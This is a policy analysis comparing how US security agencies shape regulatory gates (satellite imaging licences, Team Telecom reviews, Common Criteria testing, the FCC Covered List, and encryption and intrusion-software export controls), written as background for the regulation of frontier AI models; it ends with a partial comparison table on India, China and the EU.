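Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. Security agencies already had a say in four other American regimes, which cover imaging satellites, foreign-owned telecoms companies, commercial security products and radio equipment. The agencies' effect depends heavily on the power they hold. The Commerce Department drastically loosened its satellite rules in 2020 despite the Defense Department's formal role in them. But the FCC cannot approve a new radio device once a security agency's finding has put it on a list.

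| Role of the security agency | Regime | What it does | Time allowed | What an applicant can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Imaging satellites | Comments on applications and proposes temporary conditions | 60 days | The procedure, but not the military reasons |
| Reviewer with a clock | Foreign ownership in telecoms | Investigates the applicant and makes a recommendation to the FCC | 120 days, plus 90 for harder cases | The FCC's decision, in court |
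| Owner of the test | Security products sold to government | Runs the scheme and validates laboratory results | Up to about two years in the mid-2000s | Little, but the vendor can fix a flaw or drop the faulty feature from the test |
| Lister | Radio equipment | Finds that equipment is too risky to approve | None, since listed equipment gets no review | The FCC's rules more easily than the listing |

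### Adviser: imaging satellites

A company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate a satellite that takes pictures of the Earth. The Defense Department cares about these licences because an enemy could buy pictures of American bases and troops.

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains the current procedure. The company describes what its satellite can do, and Commerce checks whether customers can already buy substantially the same data elsewhere. The satellite goes into Tier 1 if they can get the data from a source that Commerce doesn't license (usually a foreign one), Tier 2 if only American licensees sell it, and Tier 3 if nobody else does. Commerce consults the Defense and State departments about the tier, and a senior official in either department can object to it.

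Tier 1 satellites get only the conditions the law requires. Operators in Tiers 2 and 3 must also obey "shutter control" orders, which limit what they can collect or distribute in an emergency. They also need consent from another satellite's owner before taking detailed pictures of that satellite. For Tier 3, the Defense and State departments have 21 days to propose further, temporary conditions.

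Commerce checks whether each proposed condition is lawful and whether the company could address the risk another way. But it must accept the Defense or State Department's determinations as final on most of the relevant factors, according to the text of the regulation on the legal site Counsel Stack. If the condition is lawful, it goes into the licence unless officials escalate the dispute.

A temporary condition lasts one year, usually counted from when the satellite starts working. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time. Any further extension requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State.

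Commerce has 60 days to decide on an application and must presume approval. It can refuse if it has specific, credible evidence that the company won't obey the law, but not because the satellite would endanger national security. The security agencies therefore affect what a licensee may do with its satellite much more than whether it gets a licence.

A company can appeal its tier or argue that Commerce skipped a required step, but it can't appeal the military rationale for a condition. The U.S. Code does require Commerce to tell Congress each year which applications it denied and why.

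### How the satellite rules became looser

Under the previous rules, from 2006, the agencies negotiated conditions among themselves, and a company might first see them when it got its licence. The conditions could be strict. American companies could not sell radar images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24 metres.

In May 2018 President Trump ordered Commerce to review the rules. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019), the proposed replacement, would have used technical criteria to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. NOAA expected about 40 per cent of systems to be low-risk, and fewer than 20 per cent to be both high-risk and novel. Only that last group would have faced a full interagency review and custom conditions.

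Commerce received 27 comments, many of them from satellite companies and industry groups. Commenters liked the idea of published rules but argued that the criteria would put almost all commercial systems in the high-risk group. (This may be compatible with NOAA's 40 per cent, since universities also apply for licences.) They also objected that the conditions, although milder than the existing ones, were too strict and would become harder to remove once in a regulation. Many thought the proposal could set the industry back, perhaps by decades.

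The final rule of May 2020 gave companies most of what they wanted. The Space Review, an online space-policy magazine, called it a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

| | 2006 rules | 2019 proposal | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Commerce sorts satellites | Case by case | By technical criteria for risk | By whether others already sell the data |
| Review time | 120 days or more | 90 days for a high-risk system | 60 days |
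| Permanent limits on imaging | Set privately for each licence | Published limits on radar, night-time and some infrared imaging | Almost none |
| New conditions on an existing licence | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless the licensee asks for a change |
| Foreign owners to report | Not compared here | All of them | Those with at least 10 per cent, and only if American owners hold less than half |

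Commerce mainly argued that a limit on American companies doesn't protect a military base if an enemy can buy the same picture abroad. It counted roughly 29 non-American systems in 2006 and estimated that over 250 more had since become operational or were planned. It also said strict American rules had arguably pushed some operators to set up overseas. In its view, the government would have to learn to protect itself from commercial satellites anyway, and temporary conditions would give it time to do so.

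This argument is strong when foreign images are easy to get, but the rule applies it broadly. One foreign seller can be enough to move a satellite from Tier 2 to Tier 1, which frees its operator from shutter control. If that seller then goes out of business, the satellite stays in Tier 1, even though an American restriction would work again.

The industry's comments probably influenced the final rule. Trump's order was already a year old when Commerce published the stricter proposal, so the order alone can't explain why the final rule was so much looser. Commerce also says it took the new sorting method from several commenters and its own advisory committee. But the agencies worked on the final rule in private, so outsiders can't see what the Defense Department asked for or gave up.

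The rule continued to loosen the regime after it took effect. On 19 July 2023 the first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit, and NOAA removed 39 of them. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023) reports that this ended all temporary conditions on one major type of radar imaging. For certain other types, the removal reduced the area companies could not photograph to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface.

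The Secretary of Defense kept a small number of conditions, which he must justify again every year. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the expiry showed "a healthy process" of government and industry working together. According to the same article, NOAA didn't publish a detailed list of what it had lifted, because it writes these conditions for individual companies. So we know the regime became less strict, but not exactly which capabilities the Defense Department stopped worrying about.

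### Did the reforms make satellite reviews faster?

Review times fell sharply, but much of the drop came before the 2020 rule. The table's figures for the first three years come from a presentation to NOAA's advisory committee, which SpaceNews (2018) reported, and those for the last two come from the Office of Space Commerce.

| Year | Average review | Applications finished within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
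| 2015 | 210 days | 1 of 15 |
| 2016 | 140 days | 5 of 12 |
| 2017 | 91 days | 14 of 16 |
| 2020 | 48 days | Not given |
| 2023 | 14 days | Not given |

The average fell by 196 days in total, 119 of them by 2017. Officials partly credited a 2017 agreement among the Commerce, Defense, State and Interior departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It set out how the agencies should review an application, and they invoked it 14 times in its first year. The same security agencies took part before and after the agreement, so the delays of 2015 may have been due more to the lack of a clear procedure than to the agencies' involvement.

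These figures don't isolate the effect of either reform. NOAA handled only 12 to 16 applications a year in the early period, so a few hard cases could change the average considerably. Later applicants may also have proposed simpler satellites, or copies of ones the agencies already understood. A fair test would compare how long applications for similar satellites took under each set of rules.

The House of Representatives has since passed the *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025*, which would cut the statutory limit from 120 days to 60. That would stop a future administration from restoring the longer period by changing the regulation.

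### When the government asks instead

The government has other ways to restrict satellite images. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the California company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the region by 14 days. In April it began withholding them indefinitely, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The restriction covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and other nearby conflict zones, although Planet would release some images case by case.

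Planet said it was acting "voluntarily" at the government's request, which suggests that nobody had issued a shutter-control order. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, a Reuters report in Dawn, says the government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* notes that the US government is one of Planet's largest customers. A company in that position may find a request hard to refuse, much as OpenAI did when officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

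Planet said it wanted to keep enemies from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy non-profit, thinks the restriction did more to keep the American public from understanding the war than to affect the battlefield. Commerce's reasoning from 2020 partly supports her view, because withholding American images achieves little if Iran can buy similar ones elsewhere. But even a short delay could matter if the alternatives are slower or less detailed.

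Planet restored its Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November the New York Times reported new pressure on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

An informal request of this kind has no tier, expiry date or route of appeal. The regime's written rules have narrowed steadily since 2020, but they do not include the largest restriction of 2026.

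### Reviewer with a clock: Team Telecom

The FCC licenses companies that carry communications into and out of the United States. When an applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC usually asks a group of security and law-enforcement agencies, known as Team Telecom, whether the licence would help foreign spies or make networks less secure.

Team Telecom used to work without official deadlines. The law firm Kelley Drye writes in *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses* that reviews often took nine months and sometimes much longer. During long silences, neither the applicant nor the FCC could tell whether anyone was still working on the case. In 2018, FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly complained to Congress that the agencies' repeated requests for information substantially delayed applications, according to *President Creates Regime for Federal Review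 of Foreign Telecom Transactions*.

The worst known delay involved China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator, which applied to the FCC for a licence in 2011. The security agencies reportedly took seven years to give the FCC a recommendation, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. The FCC refused the licence in 2019 on national-security and law-enforcement grounds.

In April 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13913, which turned Team Telecom into a formal committee of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, with the Attorney General as chair. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the security risk of every application. The committee sends the applicant questions and has 120 days for an initial review once the chair decides that the answers are complete.

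If the committee finds no current risk, or thinks standard conditions would address it, it can end its review there. Otherwise it has another 90 days for a second assessment. Crowell & Moring's *President Issues Executive Order Formalizing Team Telecom and Executive Branch Review* explains that the committee must then give the FCC a written analysis of the risk along with its recommendation. The FCC makes the final decision.

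The committee can meet both of its deadlines and still keep a company waiting for almost a year, because the clock starts only after the committee finishes its initial questions. If a company applies on 1 January and the questions continue until 1 June, the initial review can run until 29 September and the second assessment until 28 December. The committee can also stop the clock if an applicant fails to answer a later question. The law firm HWG (2020) warned that such discretion and loopholes could make the deadlines ineffective.

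HWG and the other firms wrote about the order when it was new, so they describe its design rather than its results. A good measure of the results would count time from when the company files its application, not from when the chair declares the answers complete.

The order also lets Team Telecom review licences that the FCC has already granted, so approval gives a company no lasting protection, as Mondaq's *Team Telecom Revamp* points out. CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies, normally doesn't reopen a deal it has cleared, but Team Telecom can review the same deal again later.

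Days after the order, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the licence of China Telecom's American subsidiary. The FCC did so in 2021. The company challenged the decision in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. Judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security.

### Owner of the test: the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The NSA and NIST set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run the testing in the United States. Since July 2002, federal policy has required agencies to buy tested products for systems that handle classified or intelligence information, with some exceptions.

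This is only a purchasing rule, but it works much like a market-access gate run by the NSA for companies that want to sell to the military or the intelligence agencies.

The Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) explains the process. The vendor writes a "security target" listing the security functions it claims for its product, then chooses and pays an accredited private laboratory to test those claims. Expert validators from a body that the NSA manages check the laboratory's results as they come in. If the product passes, that body issues a certificate and adds the product to a public list.

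The certificate covers only what the vendor claimed. GAO found that a vendor could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. For example, if a laboratory found a flaw in a firewall's remote-control function, the vendor could drop that function from the test, get a certificate for the rest and still sell the whole product. A buyer who didn't read the security target might then turn on the faulty function.

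The NSA later reduced this freedom by making laboratories test each kind of product against set requirements. NIAP (2023) describes these requirements as specific to each technology, which should leave vendors less room to choose easy claims.

NIAP officials told GAO that almost every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Of the 18 agencies that reported using evaluated products, 15 said they had benefited from them, but 10 had trouble because the products on the list were not the latest versions. A vendor could ask NIAP to check only the changes in a new version, but it first had to join a separate maintenance programme.

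Staffing was a serious problem. The number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. In the 2005 financial year the programme lost about ten validators, and training a replacement took one to two years. GAO worried that a backlog would develop. Vendors caused some of the delay, because they needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could start.

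GAO could not tell whether the programme made government systems safer, because NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found. NIAP said confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors had prevented it from doing so, so the obstacle was commercial rather than military secrecy. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed.

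These findings are 20 years old, and the programme has changed since. They don't show that an intelligence agency is a worse examiner than a civilian one, because a civilian agency with too few experts would have had similar delays.

### Lister: the FCC's Covered List

The FCC has kept its Covered List since 2021, but other bodies decide what goes on it. The *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act* requires the FCC to list equipment that Congress, or one of certain security and executive bodies, has found to pose an unacceptable risk. The *Secure Equipment Act* of 2021 required the FCC to stop authorising anything on the list.

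As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, this keeps most listed transmitters out of the American market unless they already have an authorisation. A company can't get around this by passing the ordinary radio tests.

In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, regardless of which company or country they came from. Earlier entries had mostly named particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE.

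On 7 January 2026 the FCC exempted two groups of drones and components from its Covered List until 1 January 2027. One group is on the Blue UAS list, the Defense Department's list of drones it has cleared. The other qualifies as domestic under the federal *Buy American* rules. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC acted because the Defense Department had found that neither group currently posed an unacceptable risk.

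So the Defense Department can narrow this gate as well as widen it, and can do so within weeks. A drone maker gains more by persuading the Defense Department than by persuading the FCC. But the *Buy American* exemption is a rough measure of security. A high share of American parts lowers the risk of tampering by a foreign supplier, but it doesn't show that the drone's software is secure.

Two Chinese camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, challenged their listing in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Congress had already settled that their cameras belonged on the list, so the companies could not overturn the finding of risk. But the court ordered the FCC to reconsider its own definition of "critical infrastructure", one of the uses for which the cameras were banned, because it was too broad.

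### Do security agencies make a gate stricter?

Governments bring in security agencies when they already think a product is dangerous. The decisions in those cases would probably have been stricter than average even without the agencies, so comparing them with ordinary cases exaggerates the agencies' effect.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 sensitive applications and 100 ordinary ones. On its own, it would refuse ten of the sensitive applications and one of the ordinary ones. A security agency then reviews only the sensitive applications, and the regulator refuses 14 of them. The agency has raised the refusal rate for sensitive applications by four percentage points. Comparing the sensitive applications with the ordinary ones would overstate its effect as 13 points, because the regulator would have refused sensitive applications at a rate nine points higher even without the agency.

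It is hard to tell whether security agencies changed the outcome of China Mobile's application, because the Chinese government controls the company and a civilian regulator might have refused it anyway. We can more confidently attribute the delay to the agencies, since the application reportedly spent seven of its eight years waiting for their recommendation. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of the NSA's role in controlling encryption exports, and of India's security certification of surveillance cameras.

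Refusal rates can also understate a security agency's effect. If companies expect the agency to object, some won't apply, and others will change their plans before applying. The agency could then greatly influence the market while refusing almost no applications.

The satellite case avoids some of these problems because it follows one regime over time. The Defense Department had a role in both the 2019 proposal and the 2020 rule, and the technology changed little in between, yet the final rule was far looser. A security agency's involvement doesn't guarantee a strict gate. But shutter control and the temporary conditions suggest that the rule might have been even looser without the Defense Department.

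Better evidence would come from cases that are alike except for the agency's involvement. For Team Telecom, researchers could compare companies whose foreign ownership is just high enough to trigger a review with those just below that level. If many companies restructured to stay below it, the comparison would be less reliable, but the restructuring would show how much they wanted to avoid a review. Researchers could also compare how FCC decision times changed for foreign-owned and domestic applicants after the April 2020 executive order. A change only among foreign-owned applicants would probably be due to the order.

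The most direct way to see what a security agency changes would be to compare the regulator's draft decision from before the consultation with the final licence. This would show which conditions the agency added, but it could miss those the regulator had already put in the draft because it expected an objection. Many of these documents are confidential, but GAO's auditors can get security clearances, so Congress could ask them to make the comparison and publish only the totals.

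## How did US export licensing of software shrink?

In the early 1990s, an American company needed a State Department licence to export almost any product with strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed these products as munitions, and the NSA helped review the applications. Since January 2000, companies have been able to sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after one technical review, and many products no longer need the review. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a new licence requirement for exporting hacking tools. Security companies and researchers objected, and the version that took effect in 2022 covers far less.

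### Key lengths and the Munitions List

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, unveiled a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying all 40-bit keys takes 12 seconds and all 56-bit keys about nine days. Trying all 64-bit keys would take more than six years, and trying all 128-bit keys is impractical.

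In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but most stronger products stayed on the Munitions List. Companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but many didn't want to maintain two versions of a program. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report requested by Congress, found that many vendors therefore weakened the domestic version too. It judged that the controls had worked reasonably well for hardware but were easier to evade with software, which people could send across borders electronically.

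### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to combine strong encryption with government access. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls using a secret algorithm and an 80-bit key. Each chip would also have its own second key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt it. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government bought Clipper phones and promised to make them easy to export.

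Few private customers wanted a phone whose encryption the US government could unlock, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the access mechanism and keep the encryption. The administration then tried to get similar arrangements into software, calling them "key escrow" and "key recovery".

The National Research Council's committee opposed aggressively promoting key escrow right away but supported pilot projects, according to Tech Monitor. It recommended keeping export controls but relaxing them, so that products with 56-bit keys would be easy to export. In return, vendors would give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary. Thirteen of the 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the classified details weren't essential to the policy argument.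 This made it harder for officials to answer critics by saying that the real reasons were secret.

In December 1996 the administration moved control of most commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), loosened controls less than the move to a civilian regulator suggests. A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if it committed to making or marketing products with it. The company had to renew this permission every six months by meeting agreed milestones, and the arrangement would end after two years. The bureau has since become BIS, which issued the 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

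The rule also withheld two protections that exporters of other products had. Companies could normally challenge a control by showing that foreign suppliers sold the same product, but the president ruled this out for encryption on the grounds that the relevant facts were classified. Commerce usually left publicly available software uncontrolled, unless it encrypted data. Anyone could send a printed book of encryption source code abroad, but sending the same code on a disk required a licence. The move to Commerce also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a role in reviewing applications.

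### The coalition, the bill and the court case

On 4 March 1998, companies and advocacy groups launched the coalition Americans for Computer Privacy. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Computer Encryption Resisted* (1998) reported that it opposed any new limits on encryption and wanted looser export rules. Its legal counsel, Jack Quinn, had been Clinton's White House counsel, and its executive director, Ed Gillespie, was a Republican strategist. The trade association CCIA (1998), an original member, argued that controls by one country alone would not work. The coalition also paid for television and web advertising, according to InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits*.

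The administration partly relaxed its rules that September, letting companies export strong encryption to protect data in finance, health and electronic commerce. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), companies could also sell certain products with recovery features in 42 countries, though not to arms makers. Officials would still decide other applications case by case.

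In February 1999 Representatives Bob Goodlatte and Zoe Lofgren reintroduced the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*, with more than 200 co-sponsors, including leaders of both parties. The House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000) contains the bill and the hearing on it. Under the bill, generally available software would have needed no export licence after a single 15-day technical review. The bill would also have banned the government from requiring key recovery and given the Commerce Secretary "exclusive authority" over civilian encryption exports, which would probably have ended the NSA's formal say in them.

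The bill's prospects were uncertain. Five House committees amended it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the results as contradictory in places. Clinton said he would not sign a bill that failed to protect national security and law enforcement. The bill had 200 sponsors, far short of the 290 House votes needed to override a veto.

Meanwhile, the government was losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence, so he sued in 1995. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew this decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back to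 the lower court instead.

### The rule of January 2000 and what the NSA kept

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would abandon key-length limits for most exports. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) sets out three principles: a technical review before sale, reports after export, and continued review of sales to foreign governments. The new approach didn't make key recovery a condition. In *Previous Top News 1999* (1999), EPIC, a privacy group, called the first draft of the regulations complex and burdensome, and said it fell far short of what the administration had promised.

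The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January 2000. A company that had written an e-mail program with 128-bit keys, for example, would send the bureau a description of the program and wait 30 days. If it heard nothing, it could sell the program to any private customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. If the bureau classified the program as a retail product, the company could also sell it to foreign governments. A company selling a high-capacity encrypted router to a foreign ministry would still need a licence.

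Programmers could post free source code online without review. They only had to tell the bureau where it was, which they could do by e-mail. A company could also lengthen the keys in an approved product by certifying that it had changed nothing else about the encryption.

Companies had to send copies of their review requests and sales reports to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The rule didn't name the NSA, but later versions of the regulations give an NSA e-mail address for the coordinator. Each request had to describe the product's algorithms, its key lengths and what it did to data before and after encrypting it. The NSA therefore continued to learn how American products worked and, in many cases, who bought them, even though it had given up much of its power to block sales.

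The bureau kept loosening the rules. In October 2000 it dropped the 30-day wait, and the distinction between government and private buyers, for the European Union and eight other countries. In June 2010 it let companies that registered with the government classify most ordinary encryption products themselves and report them once a year. Products such as network infrastructure and code-breaking tools still needed a review. The bureau dropped the registration requirement in 2016, and in 2021 it stopped asking for notice of most public source code that uses standard encryption.

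| Date | What companies could newly export | What stayed under tighter control | Role of the security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Most stronger encryption | NSA helps review licence applications |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, if the company commits to key recovery | Stronger products without key recovery; source code in electronic form | Justice Department joins the reviews |
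| September 1998 | Strong encryption for certain industries | Most other strong encryption | Case-by-case review of the rest |
| January 2000 | Any key length to private buyers; retail products to governments too | Other sales to governments; all sales to seven countries | Copies of review requests and sales reports go to Fort Meade |
| June 2010 | Most ordinary products, which companies classify themselves | Specialised products, which need a 30-day review | Copies of annual product lists and review requests go to the NSA |

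The NSA could more easily give up some of its control over exports because it had other ways to get at encrypted data. In her written statement to the 1999 hearing, Lofgren said she had heard that the agency had urged companies to weaken their products in return for easier export treatment. This was hearsay, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that tried among other things to influence the design of commercial products.

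### Why did the government give way?

Officials denied that companies had forced the change. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the security agencies had written the first draft of the new policy themselves (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). He said the Defense Department needed good encryption as much as anyone because it depended on computer networks. He also argued that the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complicated that they led to mistakes and security risks. Defense Secretary Cohen and Attorney General Reno were among the officials who sent the strategy to the president (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, 1999).

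These reasons are sensible, but Hamre was unlikely to admit giving in. In March 1999 the FBI had told the House subcommittee that the government should preserve the intelligence capabilities that came partly from export controls. Six months later the administration gave up most of those controls. Hamre also complained that SAFE "stripped away" meaningful technical review, although the bill as introduced included a 15-day review. The agencies stood to lose their part in that review and the sales reports that Hamre considered essential. They may have written their own policy to keep Congress from imposing one.

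Steinberg named Americans for Computer Privacy among the groups the administration had worked with over the previous year. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted support in Silicon Valley. This evidence suggests that the coalition had influence but doesn't show how much. The administration had begun relaxing the rules in 1996, before the coalition existed.

Foreign competition was part of the industry's case throughout. In 1996 the National Research Council said only that serious competition could emerge. By 1999 Lofgren claimed, without giving a source, that the United States had already lost about a third of the market. The best evidence concerns the October 2000 change. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration noted companies' fears that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and certain other countries, and promised not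 to leave American exporters at a disadvantage. The EU did this in June, including eight countries outside the union. In July the White House announced matching treatment, which the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* extended to the EU and the same eight countries.

The *Bernstein* decision probably mattered most for source code. The Commerce Department issued a statement about it the same day, according to a list of documents from the Bureau of Export Administration. But a government worried only about *Bernstein* could have exempted source code and kept licensing finished products.

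Free encryption software had made the controls look rather silly, but they still had some effect because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system. Lofgren told the subcommittee that she had gone online the night before the hearing and found strong encryption that anyone could download. People had been able to do this since 1991, when Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, and the controls lasted almost nine more years.

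The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Free software and foreign products made the controls less useful every year, while the coalition and its allies in Congress made them harder to defend. The agencies then settled for terms that let them keep examining the products. Researchers could test this explanation by checking the government's internal drafts from 1999 to see whether the agencies proposed the change before or after they began to fear that SAFE would pass.

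### A new gate for "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country applies the lists through its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for using "intrusion software" to the lists. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that people commonly call such software spyware or state trojans.

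The entry defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and also either extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The members restricted the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

The definition caused trouble because it described how the software works rather than what people use it for. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. To prove it is serious, she may write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. A spyware company would write much the same code, but she would send hers to the browser's maker, who could use it to fix the flaw.

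In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The rule would have covered some penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for products that could hide deep inside a system or exploit previously unknown flaws. It expected to issue broad licences to some buyers, but admitted that it didn't know what impact the rule would have and asked whether the rule would interfere with legitimate research.

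If an American security company's engineers in Texas had found a flaw that criminals were already exploiting, they might have needed a licence to send the technical details to colleagues in the company's Dublin office. They might also have needed one to discuss the flaw with an Indian colleague at the next desk, because US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

### The comments and the renegotiation

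BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* noted that it would substantially increase the number of controlled items while narrowing the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe warned that the burden on companies could become prohibitive. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies formed the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity to oppose the rule.

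Groups that worried about spyware also criticized the wording. The Open Technology Institute (2015) filed joint comments with other civil-society groups and Collin Anderson, a computer scientist who studies internet controls. Privacy International thought the American text lacked clear protections for security research. Their criticism was credible because they didn't sell spyware or penetration-testing products.

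BIS said within weeks that it would write a new version. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to get involved, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text. The American delegation included outside experts such as Katie Moussouris, who had helped create Microsoft's programme to reward people who report flaws. The members agreed to only minor changes that year, but in December 2017 they accepted most of what the critics needed.

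The new text exempts technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" (reporting and fixing flaws or dealing with attacks). It also excludes products that only deliver basic software updates. It covers products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old text covered any product specially designed to operate or communicate with such software.

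BIS published an American rule based on this text in October 2021, and it took effect the following March.

| | May 2015 proposal | October 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of a flaw in order to fix it | Could need a licence | Exempt |
| Penetration-testing products for private buyers in friendly countries | Need a licence, except in Canada | Need no licence in most cases |
| Private buyers in countries such as China and Russia | Need a licence | Need a licence, with exceptions for work such as incident response |
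| Government buyers in those countries | Need a licence | Need a licence in most cases |
| Exporter has reason to know that the buyer will hack without permission | No separate rule | Cannot use the new exception |

The critics' influence is easier to see here than in the encryption case. BIS published a full draft, dropped it after the comments, and cited those comments when it explained the 2021 rule. But BIS had admitted from the start that it didn't know what the draft would do, so the critics were opposing a policy that officials weren't determined to keep.

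It is harder to say whether the narrower gate still catches spyware, and even the 2013 wording did not guarantee that. Italy had already adopted that wording by July 2015, when hackers published the internal e-mails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that had sold to repressive governments. The Italian authorities had given the company a broad export authorisation, which they revoked in 2016. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, on a list of firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing a company leaves researchers alone, but the government has to find out about the company's conduct first.

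### Where the two cases meet and differ

Critics of the encryption and intrusion software controls argued that rules meant to hinder attackers would hurt defenders. For encryption, they could point to American customers using weak products because companies didn't want to make separate domestic and export versions. For intrusion software, they had mostly predictions, because the 2015 rule never took effect. But the predictions were specific, and BIS had no estimate of its own to compare them with.

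The critics also proposed loosening the controls without abolishing them. The National Research Council proposed giving the government source code in exchange for easier exports, and SAFE kept a brief technical review. For intrusion software, the critics helped write exemptions for identifiable activities such as reporting a flaw. Officials could accept these proposals without agreeing that the original danger was imaginary.

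The encryption critics had a harder job than the critics of the 2015 rule, because they faced agencies that had used the controls for decades and had learned secrets through them. Freeing most commercial products took four major revisions between 1996 and 2000. The critics of the 2015 rule stopped it within weeks but waited six years for a replacement, partly because the original wording came from an agreement that the United States could not change alone.

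The two gates also shrank in different ways. After 2000, the NSA saw the details of many encryption products whose export it could no longer block. The 2021 rule exempts most security work from licensing, but it usually still requires a licence for sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

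## Have manufacturers narrowed security certification in India, China and the EU?

India, China and the EU have all narrowed security rules for hardware or software after manufacturers objected. In 2009 China dropped compulsory certification for security products sold to private buyers, but it introduced a similar requirement eight years later. India replaced a licence for imported laptops with a lighter authorisation, but later refused to delay its security tests for surveillance cameras.

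| Case | Who objected | What they asked for | What they got | Security agencies' role | Did the requirement return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop imports, India, 2023 | Computer makers, US government | Delay | A lighter authorisation | None visible | Authorisation remains |
| Cameras, India, 2025 | 17 foreign and Indian makers | Delay | A refusal | Intelligence agencies warn about risky cameras | It never went away |
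| Smartphones, India, 2026 | Phone makers, privacy advocates | No source code review | Exemption while talks continued | None visible; civilian ministries set the standards | Unsettled |
| Encryption, China, 2000 | US companies and trade groups | A smaller scope | Exemption for most commercial products | Encryption commission works with the spy service | A later draft threatened the exemption |
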